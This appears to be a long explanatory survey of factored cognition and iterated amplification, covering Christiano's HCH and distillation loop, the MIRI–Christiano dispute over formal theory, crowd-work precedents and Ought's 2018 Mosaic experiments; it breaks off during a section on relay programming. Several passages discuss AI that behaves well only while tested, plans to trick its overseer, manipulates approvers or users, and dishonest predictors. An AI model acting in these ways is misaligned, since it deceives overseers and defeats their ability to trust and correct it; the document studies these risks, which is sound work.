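# Factored cognition experiments with human participants, and whether amplification needs a formal theory first

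## How amplification is meant to work and what a test must show

Factored cognition means solving a thinking task by splitting it into small pieces that workers can do without knowing the whole. Amplification applies this idea to artificial intelligence. A person or model can answer harder questions by delegating sub-questions to copies or assistants. The AI researcher Paul Christiano developed the proposal from 2016 on as a way to train AI systems for work that people cannot check. Ought, a non-profit research group, tried the idea with human participants from 2018 to 2020, and from 2021 language models did the workers' tasks instead. Researchers have disagreed almost from the start about whether such trials can show that amplification works and deserves trust, or whether it needs a mathematical theory first.

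### Work that nobody can check

Training an AI system requires some signal of how well it is doing. For a game of Go, a program can compute the winner, and for a photograph, a person can supply the right label. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or designing a city's transit system, for which neither kind of signal is available. One person cannot do such a task, or understand enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. The results eventually show how well an attempt worked, but a model learns very slowly if it has to wait ten years for feedback. Developers therefore usually train on a proxy. For example, a developer who cannot measure long-term benefit to society may measure user satisfaction instead, but a system optimized strongly enough for satisfaction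 may end up manipulating users into giving high ratings.

Human experts pose the same difficulty. Ought's 2019 talk *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* gives the example of a patient choosing between laser eye surgery and glasses. One adviser warns that the risk of complications outweighs the benefits, and another promises that the surgery will pay for itself within ten years. The patient cannot wait ten years to learn who was right, and cannot check the advisers' reasoning because they know more than the patient does. If the advisers care only about being picked and paid, the patient needs a way of choosing an adviser that rewards the better answer.

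### The loop

Christiano starts from the idea that a person who cannot get an answer to a question can often get answers to its parts. His *Capability amplification* (2016) describes a question-answering system that cannot say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person breaks the question into parts the system can already answer, asking how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms). From these answers, the person concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble.

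The training method uses a person, H, and a model, X. H receives a question, asks copies of X a fixed number of sub-questions, reading each reply before asking the next, and then writes an answer. Christiano and colleagues call this arrangement Amplify^H(X). They then train X to predict the answers the arrangement produces, a step called distillation, so that one fast model does alone what had taken a person and several copies of X. H then works with copies of the improved X, and the cycle repeats. Because human time is expensive, a second model learns to imitate how H chooses sub-questions and combines the replies, and it generates most of the training data.

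At first X answers at random and can't help H, so X starts by learning to answer the questions H can answer unaided. H can then break slightly harder questions into ones X can already answer. X learns to answer those harder questions too, and the range grows with each round. A small improvement per round is enough. If ten copies of X working together do only ten percent better than one copy, X still has something better than itself to imitate.

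Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. In AlphaGo Zero, a search procedure consults a neural network many times to find a better move than the network would pick by itself, and the network then learns to predict the outcome of the search. The rules of Go determine who won, whereas amplification has no standard for a good answer outside the loop, so the standard depends entirely on how H chooses sub-questions and weighs the replies. Any bad habit of H's, or any sub-answer that misleads H, therefore directly affects what X learns next.

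Distillation also makes the scheme practical. Each further level of delegation would otherwise multiply the number of workers, but with distillation each round needs only one person's attention and a handful of calls to a model, while the final model approximates a team that has grown exponentially. However, the model keeps none of the team's structure. It learns whatever shortcuts reproduce the answers, and nobody can read through its steps as they could read through a tree of written questions and replies.

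### The unlimited tree and a small one

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, first posted in January 2016, describes where the loop would lead if nothing went wrong. Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he had the machine, so he consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, without end. The name HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody can build HCH, but it serves as a precise target for systems that people can build. It is also an upper limit, because amplifying a person will not accomplish a task that copies of that person could not accomplish together under any arrangement.

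Readers of the post raised two problems. If Hugh passes every question down unchanged, no Hugh ever does any work, so he has to answer what he can and pass down only smaller questions. The second problem is more serious. An answer could be so persuasive that every Hugh who reads it repeats it, and a tree full of that answer would still fit the definition. Christiano agreed that the definition allows many solutions when the chain of questions never ends, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones.

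Suppose each reader in a finite tree may see 500 words and may put five sub-questions to other readers who work under the same rule. The first level of delegation has 5 readers, the second 25, and the third 125. If the 125 readers at the third level each read a different 500-word passage, together they cover 62,500 words, the length of a short novel, though no one in the tree reads more than 500.

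The reader at the top knows only a summary of the novel. Five replies have to fit into that reader's 500 words, so each can be at most 100 words long. Each reader at the bottom condenses 500 words of the novel to 100. The 25 readers above them each condense five of those replies to 100 words, and the next five readers do the same. The top reader therefore receives 500 words in place of 62,500, or one word for every 125. If the detail that matters survives each condensation nine times in ten, it survives all three about 73 percent of the time, and about 35 percent of the time in a deeper tree that needs ten.

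Connecting facts that different readers hold is a harder problem than chance. One reader may see a character pocket a key, and another may see a locked door sixty pages later. Neither has a reason to report it unless someone above them asks about keys or doors, and that person hasn't read any of the text. Follow-up questions help, but each counts toward the limit of five. *Capability amplification* also lets workers pass pointers, which are references to material or to other workers, in place of text. This way nothing has to be discarded, but someone still has to know which pointer to open.

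Some tasks may be impossible to condense. Christiano asks how people who have never learned calculus, and who have one day each, could write a good textbook on general relativity. No worker would have time to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread across many workers, who would still have to write correct sentences. In the discussion under *Humans Consulting HCH*, a reader asked what ten levels of people could do with a day and ten queries each. Christiano guessed that, given pointers, they could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day is too short even to become fluent in calculus, but neither of them had any data.

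### Capability and trust

Cotra lists three properties that the scheme seems to need. First, distillation must preserve alignment, meaning that the trained model still does what its overseer would want. Second, amplification must preserve alignment too. Third, at least some people must be able to reach arbitrarily high ability by delegating, given enough time and memory. The third property is the strongest form of the capability claim. An experiment can address a weaker form, that small pieces of work can add up to answers as good as an unrestricted expert's. The first two properties make up the trust claim, that the assembled system stays honest and does what its users intend as it grows.

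Either claim can be true without the other. A tree of careful, well-meaning readers may be honest and still miss the key and the door. A very able tree may contain one worker who wants a particular answer and knows how to phrase a reply so that the reader above accepts it. Christiano also saw a trade-off between the two. The more guarded the person in the tree is, the more likely the system is to reflect that person's interests, but the less it can do.

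Cotra mentions that Ought was gathering evidence on the capability claim and on the part of the trust claim that concerns amplification, but does not list distillation. A tree made of people contains no trained model, so even strong performance would not be evidence about whether training preserves good intentions.

### People with small windows

The experiments used people partly because Ought judged machine learning in 2019 too weak to answer complex questions in ordinary language. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) adds that alignment methods of this kind depend on how people reason, including their biases, and that problems on the human side may appear only in realistic arguments about realistic questions. The models of the day could not conduct such arguments, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the AI systems' part. This is like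 the "Wizard of Oz" technique in interface design, except that the participants would know about it. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes the next step as gradually automating the participants' work.

Human participants are imperfect stand-ins for copies of one model. Unlike the copies, they get tired and differ widely in skill, but they also bring common sense and, mostly, good will, which a future model might lack.

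Experimenters simulate a problem too large for one person by giving each worker a context limit, a cap on what the worker may see or do. Ought's *Factored Cognition* sets the cap in minutes. It describes a person who has 15 minutes at a computer to answer a question, and then supposes that this person can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves who have 15 minutes each. Most people could not answer a question about supersymmetry in 15 minutes, much as nobody could work out the risks of a vast engineering project in a lifetime. Other caps limit the number of words or characters. Because the limit is artificial, the experimenters can read the whole text themselves, establish the ground truth, and score the result, which nobody can do for a problem that really is too large.

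Experiments that cap how much each worker reads lose some of the difficulty. A long article cut into pieces is hard because the facts lie far apart, but each fact is easy to grasp. The obstacle that most interested Christiano in 2016 was a concept slightly too complicated for any single worker. A cap on reading length need not produce that obstacle, though a tight cap on time comes closer.

### Three things a test could show

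The plainest result would be success on tasks with known answers, which would support the capability claim for that kind of task and that depth of tree. Failure is harder to interpret, because the participants may have divided the task badly, or no tree may be able to do it. A formal theory could distinguish these two cases. *Capability amplification* defines an obstruction as a split of all possible systems into a lower and a higher group, such that amplifying a member of the lower group never yields anything as good as a member of the higher. Christiano's toy example is a person whose brain holds an arbitrary yes or no for every string of digits, and who can give the answer only after hearing the string at one digit per second. If each round of amplification lasts an hour, the answers for strings that take longer than an hour to recite stay out of reach, however many rounds follow. He wanted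 theory to produce both a method that reaches many abilities and an argument that no method reaches more.

If everyone in an experiment was trying to help, getting known answers right is weak evidence that the method can be trusted. Experimenters can therefore add a participant whose job is to get a wrong answer accepted, and see whether a judge, the context-limited person who decides between answers, still picks the right one. A good result means that this participant could not fool these judges, whereas a theory would aim to cover every possible way of fooling a judge. Irving and Askell made a hypothesis of this kind about debate, a related method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. It holds that the best possible play results in true and useful answers. They also suspected that there is a threshold of judge ability, above which debate leads judges towards the truth and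 below which it leads them deeper into their own biases. A proof could cover how the debaters play, but only data on real people can show which side of the threshold the judges are on.

Amplification is ultimately meant for tasks that nobody can check. Tests can't score performance on those tasks, so they can at most give grounds for extrapolating to them. Ought planned to widen the gap between judge and expert in stages, from articles the judge had not read to books, then to anything findable through Google, then to expertise the judge could never acquire in reasonable time. Steady results across these stages would be some evidence that the method extends to tasks nobody can check, but they would not rule out a failure that begins only when the experts are far smarter than any person.

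Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* tries to state what would. Take two sets of beliefs, 𝔼¹ and 𝔼², and an onlooker with beliefs 𝔼. From the onlooker's standpoint 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

One set of beliefs, 𝔼¹, dominates another, 𝔼², from an onlooker's point of view if the onlooker, knowing both, adopts 𝔼¹ and would do so whatever else they learned about the two. For example, if a bridge's safe load is about 10 tonnes according to 𝔼¹ and about 20 according to 𝔼², the onlooker accepts the estimate of 10. A family of question-answering systems is universal if, for every computation, the member matched to that computation dominates any beliefs one could reasonably ascribe to the computation. If the computation then produces a plan to trick the system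 overseeing it, the onlooker does not expect the plan to work.

That is only an expectation. Christiano called the definition preliminary, and it leaves open what counts as reasonably ascribing a belief. It is also hard to satisfy under context limits. People who may see only small inputs lose any knowledge and skill they can use only with large ones, so a tree of them cannot be universal from the standpoint of anyone who still has that knowledge. Christiano thought a standpoint without it might still be good enough to feel safe about, but had no settled way to tell.

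## The dispute over whether theory must come first, 2016 to 2018

The case for putting theory first came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make very capable AI safe. Researchers in its main programme, agent foundations, want mathematical accounts of how an agent should reason, make decisions and trust other agents, and they want them before anybody builds a powerful agent. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, want designers to understand exactly what problem a system should solve and why their design should solve it. They thought work on stating the problem could start right away, although explaining a design would have to wait until one existed.

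Those who think theory must come first use computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly, by laying out every possible line of play as a tree and working backward from the final positions. No computer can search the full tree, and Deep Blue, which beat the world champion decades later, relied on shortcuts, but its designers knew from Shannon's work that those shortcuts were approximating a full search.

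Nate Soares, writing for MIRI in 2015, turned this into a way of choosing research problems by asking what we still could not do with a computer the size of Jupiter and a very simple goal. His example is a program that makes as much diamond as possible. A brute-force learner can find hypotheses that predict its sensor readings, but it treats each one as a black box. Nobody knew how to make it identify what in a hypothesis represents carbon atoms, or keep track of them after it learns that atoms have parts. Another problem on MIRI's list is how an agent can justifiably trust a successor smarter than itself, whose actions it cannot work out in advance. This problem is close to amplification, where each round produces a more capable model than the last.

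### Why passing tests was not enough

In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular alternating signal. One of the resulting designs did not use the capacitors a human engineer would rely on. Its circuit tracks acted as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Soares pointed out that tests on a simulated circuit board would have missed this, because the testers would have simulated only the features they thought mattered. He wrote that extensive testing is "essential, but not sufficient".

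In a 2016 Stanford talk, published as MIRI's *AI Alignment*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky described a safeguard that fails because the system gets smarter. In his example, a robot has to fill a cauldron without disturbing much else, and its designers penalize each action for every item it affects in the robot's model of the world. The penalty works while the model is crude. Then the robot discovers Newton's law of gravitation, under which moving any particle slightly pulls on all the others. Every action now affects everything, so all actions carry the same penalty and the robot has no reason to prefer the less disruptive ones.

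Yudkowsky's article *context disaster* makes the argument general. Draws from one barrel give statistical guarantees about later draws from the same barrel, but not about a different barrel, and an AI before and after it becomes much more capable may be two different barrels. Let V measure what people value, with V = 0 if they never switch the AI on, and let U measure what the AI pursues. Let π₁ be the plan that scores highest on U among the few plans open to the AI while it is weak, and π₂ the highest-scoring plan among the many open to it later. The designers are in trouble if

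𝔼[V | π₁] > 0 but 𝔼[V | π₂] < 0.

An AI that pursues smiles may make people happy while that is its best method, and tests during this period would look excellent. Once it can manufacture microscopic smiling faces, it may switch to that.

These problems can arise without deceit, but deceit makes them worse. Suppose someone promises you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion. On Tuesday you ask for five-dollar bills to see whether this person is generous. Both an altruist and a con man would hand them over. The likelihood ratio is about 1:1, so if you began with odds of four to one in favour of an altruist, you still have the same odds after a hundred bills. Yudkowsky allowed that other kinds of evidence could help, such as a record of the AI's thinking that captures its first intention to hide something.

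The con-man argument depends on someone having a reason to behave well only during the test. Participants in an experiment who sincerely try to answer a question, and succeed, have shown that people can do it that way, so the argument barely affects the capability claim. It does bear on the trust claim, and amplification is especially vulnerable to it because every round of training moves the system to new cases that earlier tests didn't sample.

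In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, reviewed MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" research, the core of agent foundations. He gave it about a 10 percent chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI. He had found no case in which a complete mathematical description of this kind had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. He also thought that if designers lacked some fundamental understanding, at least some of the resulting failures would probably appear early, in weaker systems, where alert researchers could learn from them. He conceded that there would be no such warning from an AI that behaved well only until it was powerful enough to misbehave.

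Soares replied that MIRI was not asking for proofs that a system is safe. He expected that a serious design flaw would usually produce a system that doesn't work, or one that its developers can see is misaligned but can't fix. He compared the dangerous mistakes to a decision from the early 1970s about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later. On this view, developers might well see early failures, but too late, because the mistake would already be built into everything else.

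### Would solving agent foundations solve amplification?

Dewey thought that training AI to reason from human examples and feedback, an approach he took largely from Christiano, was more promising than MIRI's approach. A commenter objected that Christiano's ideas might look better only because fewer people had examined them. Christiano agreed that they had received less discussion, but said they were easier to criticize because he had got as far as writing code. He also thought MIRI would eventually run into many of the same problems, such as how to break thinking into smaller steps. He claimed that amplification is easier in a formal sense, because a solution to MIRI's agent foundations problem would also solve capability amplification, but not the reverse.

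He argues that MIRI's programme, if it succeeded, would break thinking into steps explicit enough for transistors to carry out, such as making one logical deduction or adjusting the probability of one hypothesis. People can carry out any step a transistor can, and many more, so they could use MIRI's breakdown too. The commenter did not see how this would help, because a solution might be "search exhaustively for the action that scores highest on your utility function", the function that ranks outcomes by how good they are. The person in the amplification tree has no such function. A theory of how an agent with well-defined values keeps them while improving itself has little relevance to short-lived people who do not fully know their own values.

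Shannon's chess method shows how far Christiano's claim holds. A huge number of clerks could together play perfect chess, even if none of them played well. Each clerk would take one position, pass every position that is one move further on to another clerk, wait for the results, and report the best one for the player whose turn it is. A solution in principle therefore does provide a decomposition, but nobody could ever employ enough clerks. The method also works only because the last clerk in each chain can recognize checkmate, and no equivalent rule exists for deciding which of two transit systems is better.

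Christiano's claim therefore holds only if "solving agent foundations" includes finding an efficient procedure and a usable statement of what people want. MIRI didn't promise that much. Soares had written that the point of solving a problem in principle is not to run the resulting algorithm, and Soares and Fallenstein treated learning human values as a separate problem. The other half of the claim seems more plausible, because a tree of people might answer hard questions well by using judgement that nobody can write down as rules, without advancing the theory of reasoning.

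The clerks' good intentions, however, make no difference to how they play, because the procedure leaves them nothing to decide. If people amplify themselves by carrying out steps meant for transistors, only the theory can give a reason to trust the result. Yudkowsky suspected that a large enough tree of people would end up working this way anyway.

### Yudkowsky's objections and Christiano's replies

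In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote up his objections to Christiano's approach, warning that he might have misunderstood it. The published critique included Christiano's replies.

Yudkowsky complained that the scheme had many free variables, and that each answer he got seemed to fix one difficulty by making another worse. He readily accepted that a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things. But training needs many examples of how the workers behave, and nobody can collect enough of them if each takes a person a month, so the workers get a day. Exact imitation of a good person would preserve the person's goodness, but would require an extremely powerful AI. A weaker AI could manage a rough imitation, but that might not preserve the goodness. Yudkowsky wanted to see one setting of all the variables at which the whole scheme works. Christiano didn't offer one, and answered that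 nobody was claiming to have finished solving alignment and that the main question was which directions were most promising. This is a reasonable description of research, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's complaint.

The most important objection for experiments with people concerns decomposition. Christiano had described workers who live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, with none of them seeing the whole task. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but produces Chinese replies by following written rules. The system as a whole may understand Chinese even though the person doesn't. By the same reasoning, kind people can operate an unkind system, because their kindness affects only what they understand.

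Yudkowsky gave a test case in which the workers are copies of a person who begins the day knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end of it. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no everyday metaphor to explain it. He could see them doing it only by blindly running some larger algorithm, in which case their good intentions would have no influence on the outcome. He doubted that people of somewhat below-average intelligence, living one day each, would ever invent even the wheel.

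Christiano replied that he thought misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization, such as a search for whatever wins approval, and that he was not arguing that a system is aligned because its parts are. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no such optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing it, and repeat. Yudkowsky warned that the group might get smarter by running a search for whatever its members approve of, and that this search would learn to manipulate them. Christiano agreed that this would put them back where they started. He thought the underlying disagreement was about how far thinking can be decomposed, and that the obvious way to settle it was to run the experiment.

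Yudkowsky also imagined a neural network that plays Go slightly better the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to reach the first one's end result immediately, runs it further from there, and repeats the process. If the original network would eventually stop improving, the copies will stop at the same point, because they get no outside score showing which moves are better. Amplification can therefore work only if the thing being amplified could become very smart given unlimited time. Christiano accepted the point but didn't think it was a strong objection. He believed that people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each person had only a short time.

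The remaining objections concern imitation. A developer can easily check that a program solves Rubik's Cube, but it is much harder to check that the program doesn't also do something else, such as make the computer's memory chips emit mobile-phone signals. Yudkowsky thought exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, and this idea interested him more than anything else in Christiano's work. But imitating someone is harder than outperforming them. Playing Go so much like an old master that scholars can't tell the difference takes more skill than beating him. An AI that could imitate a person perfectly would therefore already be dangerously capable, while one that merely fooled human judges could differ from the person in any way those judges can't detect.

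Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he wasn't relying on it. He was counting on a smarter overseer with insight into the model's thinking to spot harmful side effects, and on further techniques to find the situations in which the model might behave badly. Imitations might then make plenty of mistakes without becoming dangerous. He wrote that if someone convinced him that either of these was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

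Yudkowsky and Christiano also argued over how many observations of people the training would need. One idea was to train a million AI predictors of human behaviour, in the hope that at least one would be honest, and discard the others by comparing their predictions with what people do. Yudkowsky supposed that a dishonest predictor moves one millionth of its probability from true messages to false ones. Each observation then multiplies its odds relative to an honest predictor by 1 − 10⁻⁶. After a million observations its odds have fallen only by a factor of about e, or 2.7, and a thousandfold fall takes about seven million. Yudkowsky doubled this to 14 million to allow for predictors that do well by chance, and each observation would take a person a day. Christiano's best guess was that a cleverer method would need only a small, fixed number of observations per bad predictor. He agreed that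 a millionfold slowdown would be unacceptable, and he had already become pessimistic about using a large crowd of predictors.

Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme could not produce an aligned and powerful AI unless its builders already had one, though he still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano agreed that most of the difficulties were real but thought that MIRI's approach would face them too. He regarded work on topics such as decision theory as a way of putting off the key problems, although some years later he took up theoretical work himself.

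### Five tasks with an algorithm in the human's place

Later in 2018 Christiano and colleagues published the first trial of the full training loop. It did not test whether people can decompose problems, because a hand-written algorithm took the place of H, the person who splits up the questions. They used five puzzles with known answers:

| Task | Question | How the algorithm splits it | Times the algorithm was consulted |
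|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is an item after k identical shuffles? | Ask about half the shuffles, then about the other half | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of this variable? | Look up its definition, then ask for the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the total over all entries that match a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
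| Union find | Which label belongs to this point's group? | Find a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

The algorithm splits a question about 13 shuffles into two questions about six. The first is where the item is after six shuffles, and the second is where an item starting from that place would be after six more. The algorithm then looks up the effect of the last shuffle. Questions about six shuffles are split into questions about three. Five halvings reduce even 63 shuffles to one, so no step is hard. The puzzles started with 8 elements and grew towards 64 as the model, X, passed 85 percent accuracy at each size.

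X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples, whereas amplification needed only the thousands of decompositions in the table. Errors built up with depth, because X can answer a hard question correctly only if it answers several easier ones correctly. But training stayed stable, even though the answers X learned from kept changing as it improved.

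This is good evidence that the training loop can work without an outside score. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about the Go network, because the experiments met his condition by design. The hand-written rules lead to the right answers if followed to the end, however slowly. The algorithm used no judgement and had no biases that a misleading sub-answer could exploit. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments gave no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

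They gave reasons to expect that people can. Organizations often outperform individuals, and copies of a model would be easier to manage than employees, since they have no careers to protect and no office politics. To compare two transit systems, one copy could estimate construction costs and another could look for groups of passengers a design serves badly, while a person weighs the answers. The comparison with organizations is weaker than it looks, because employees may spend years learning how the whole organization works, while Yudkowsky's doubts were about workers who have a day and never see the whole.

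### What each side expected of people

Neither side forecast numerical results for an experiment with human participants, so their predictions have to be inferred from their arguments. If Christiano was right, groups working under tight time limits should solve problems that no member could solve alone under the same limits, and should improve as the trees get larger. He expected amplified systems to do things that seemed to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimization. Repeated failure by groups on tasks that seemed easy to divide would count against him.

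If Yudkowsky is right, groups could still succeed at many tasks whose parts anyone can grasp quickly. But when a task depends on an idea that takes longer to learn than any worker has, the group should either get stuck or succeed by following a procedure that none of its members understands. Experimenters could not detect the second outcome from a score, so they would have to read the workers' notes to see whether anybody knew what the group was doing.

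Christiano wanted to know in advance what Yudkowsky expected to work and what he expected to fail. He asked for simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed. The only task they had discussed in detail was Hessian-free optimization, which Christiano considered far beyond the machine learning of the time.

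## Reading questions and programming puzzles in small pieces, 2018

Researchers had been splitting complex jobs among strangers for years before Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about how far thinking can be decomposed. These researchers mostly used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market where people do short tasks, such as labelling a picture, for a few cents each. They wanted to know whether the same people could produce something bigger together.

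### Crowds that wrote articles

In 2011 a group at Carnegie Mellon University built CrowdForge, a system that divides a job into stages and posts each piece on Mechanical Turk. For an encyclopedia article about New York City, one worker wrote an outline, others each looked up one fact for one of its headings, and others turned the facts under a heading into a paragraph. The researchers made five articles this way, which took an average of 36 tasks and cost an average of $3.26 each. They also paid eight people about $3 each to write a whole article alone. Fifteen raters scored each article out of five. The group articles averaged 4.01, the individual ones 3.75, and the Simple English Wikipedia article on the city 3.95.

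A quarter-point difference is small with so few articles. The experiment also compared what $3 buys from a crowd with what it buys from one person in a hurry, whereas the capability claim is about matching an expert who works without restrictions. One of the group articles turned out badly because its outline was bad and every later contributor filled in the headings they were given.

The group then tried to turn a scientific paper into a news story. The paper showed that social influence helps determine which songs become popular. Two professional journalists helped plan the story, which took 31 kinds of task and 262 contributions from workers, and cost about $100. In the first version of one task, workers had to read the paper and name the one thing a general reader most needed to know, which was too much for them. They did better with a shorter text and an example taken from another story.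 Their opening paragraphs impressed one of the journalists, but none of their openings or descriptions mentioned an important finding, that it is very hard to predict which songs will succeed. The paper's first author said that many real reporters had missed it too.

*The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016) describes a later attempt to do without the few people who usually keep the big picture in mind. Each worker saw only part of the whole. According to the university's announcement, *Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016), a program sorted the workers' findings and built the report's structure from them. The researchers tried 11 questions, including how to unclog a bathroom drain and how to fix a PlayStation 3 that shows a solid yellow light. Paid reviewers rated the articles significantly higher than comparable web pages, including some by well-known experts, with the exception of travel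 sites. Each article cost about $100.

This result is better than CrowdForge's, and the comparison is tougher. But somebody had already fixed a PlayStation and posted the instructions, so the workers could find, judge and arrange what other people knew without working out anything new.

Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argued in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* that planned sequences of tasks constrain complex work. CrowdForge illustrates the difficulty. Its designers had to specify every stage in advance, and for the news story they rewrote some of the tasks several times after seeing what workers could manage, so the process still involved someone who understood the whole job.

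Amplification can't depend on one person to plan the decomposition, because it is meant for jobs that nobody understands as a whole. The workers have to break down the job themselves, at every level, while each sees only a small part. Crowd-work researchers also had to consider cost, but cost matters less for amplification because of distillation.

### Ought before its experiments

Andreas Stuhlmüller co-founded and ran Ought, and Christiano sat on its board. In talks in spring 2018, Stuhlmüller argued that most AI training rewards results and leaves the reasoning behind them unobserved. He wanted to train AI systems on human reasoning, with each step recorded along with the information available to the person who took it. Any bad outcome would then have to result from steps that people had endorsed. He thought this was a much better starting point, though far from a guarantee of good behaviour.

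Stuhlmüller later stressed that factored cognition is a research question, and that even if the answer is positive, developers would need a way to use it to train systems they can trust. Ought's 2018 experiments therefore addressed whether people can solve problems by working on small pieces.

In March 2018 Ought published a review of ways to split up thinking, and then built two prototypes, a web app called Mosaic and a command-line program called Patchwork. By the middle of the year, Ought had tested Mosaic only informally, with one user at a time. Someone who answers every question in a tree knows the whole problem, so these tests could not show how much harder the work becomes when the workers are isolated from each other. Ought had planned to postpone extensive experiments until its software could reuse earlier answers automatically, but it now thought it should already have run simple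 ones with several people.

Ought had also tried to predict people's judgements with machine learning. In a project with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, participants judged how likely statements were to be true, first quickly and then after more thought. The researchers then trained models to predict the slow judgements mostly from quick ones. Stuhlmüller spent about 400 hours on this, and Ought concluded that the scientific gain was small for the effort. The data had too many problems, and two researchers predicting by hand did about as well as a simple model. Ought put this work on hold until it had data from factored cognition.

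### Reading questions in Mosaic

The basic unit in Mosaic is a workspace, a page for one question. Its user can write notes, ask sub-questions, and send back an answer. Each sub-question opens its own workspace, where another user sees that question and any material sent with it, but not the rest of the tree of questions. Users can also pass on pointers to longer texts.

Suppose the top-level question is why a character in a story refuses an inheritance. The participant who gets it might ask one person which paragraph describes the refusal, then ask another what reason that paragraph gives. The second person doesn't need to know about the inheritance. But if the real reason is in a different paragraph, their answer will miss it.

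Ought added several ways to keep each piece of work small. A time budget gives a workspace a set number of seconds or minutes, which its user can spend working or pass on to sub-questions. A character limit restricts how much text can enter and leave a workspace. A scheduler assigns the work, spreads people evenly over the main questions, and waits for sub-questions to be finished before returning to the question that prompted them. Ought had expected a human manager to do this, but the job proved too difficult.

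Over two months in late 2018, Ought ran seven one-hour sessions online, about one a week. Each had 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organizations. All but one of the sessions used reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Every session except the last had a time limit, usually 90 seconds per workspace. Someone reading 250 words a minute can read about 375 words in 90 seconds, with no time left to think or write. The sessions took about 50 person-hours in total, including discussion of what had gone wrong.

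The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted, which Ought blamed on the one-hour limit. It estimated that a reading question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes takes at least 1 to 2 hours with factored cognition. That is at least twelve times as long, if the 5-minute questions take an hour and the 10-minute questions take two.

Ought did not make clear whether these were elapsed hours or hours of work added up across participants. If they were hours of work, the tree used about twelve times as much labour as a single reader. If they were elapsed hours, the ratio depends on how many people worked on each question. One session had five main questions, so 7 to 10 people spread evenly would be 1.4 to 2 per question, and the tree would have used roughly 17 to 24 times as much labour as one reader.

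Both figures might be harmless for amplification, though no employer would accept them. If every question took twelve times as long regardless of difficulty, distillation could make up for most of the slowdown. A slowdown that grows with difficulty would be far worse, because beyond some level of difficulty the tree would never finish. Ought's estimate covers only one fairly easy kind of question, so it cannot show whether the slowdown is constant or grows with difficulty.

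Ought also thought the 90-second limit made the task harder in the wrong way, because it made people frantic as well as forcing them to split up the work. Ought became more optimistic about limiting text instead, for example by letting participants read and write at most 400 characters in each workspace. Participants could then think for as long as they needed about a very small part of the problem, which is closer to what Ought wanted to study.

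To save time, Ought introduced oracles, participants who have unlimited time and know all the background. They answer the sub-questions that seem least informative, such as those that a group could clearly answer by splitting them further, and leave the interesting ones to everyone else. This is sensible when participants have only an hour, but someone has to decide in advance which branches would clearly have worked, which is part of what the experiment is meant to test. An oracle's answer is also probably better than the one a real branch would have sent up, so using oracles avoids some of the errors that would otherwise build up in the tree.

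The participants also had to learn how to work together. They proposed rules for matters such as whether to spend a workspace's leftover time or give it back, but at the end of the year they still did not follow them consistently. Ought concluded that it needed a mostly fixed group who could practise and improve their strategies. It also dropped an early rule that users should hold back, for instance by not using all their time, and let them do anything the software allowed.

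Stuhlmüller defended working with a small group who already understood the research. He thought it was easy to run experiments that keep people busy without revealing anything about the question of interest, and he saw the sessions as a way to get feedback on the setup. The setup therefore changed a lot from week to week. This was probably the fastest way to improve Mosaic, but the seven sessions can't be treated as one larger experiment, so they can't show whether groups improved with practice or whether bigger trees did better than small ones.

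### Ten minutes each

In 2017 the programmer Buck Shlegeris had been reading Christiano's posts about amplification and thought they could be turned into a game, which he called relay programming. The first player gets a difficult programming puzzle by email and has ten minutes to write the email that the second player will see. The second player also gets ten minutes, and so on until somebody solves the puzzle.

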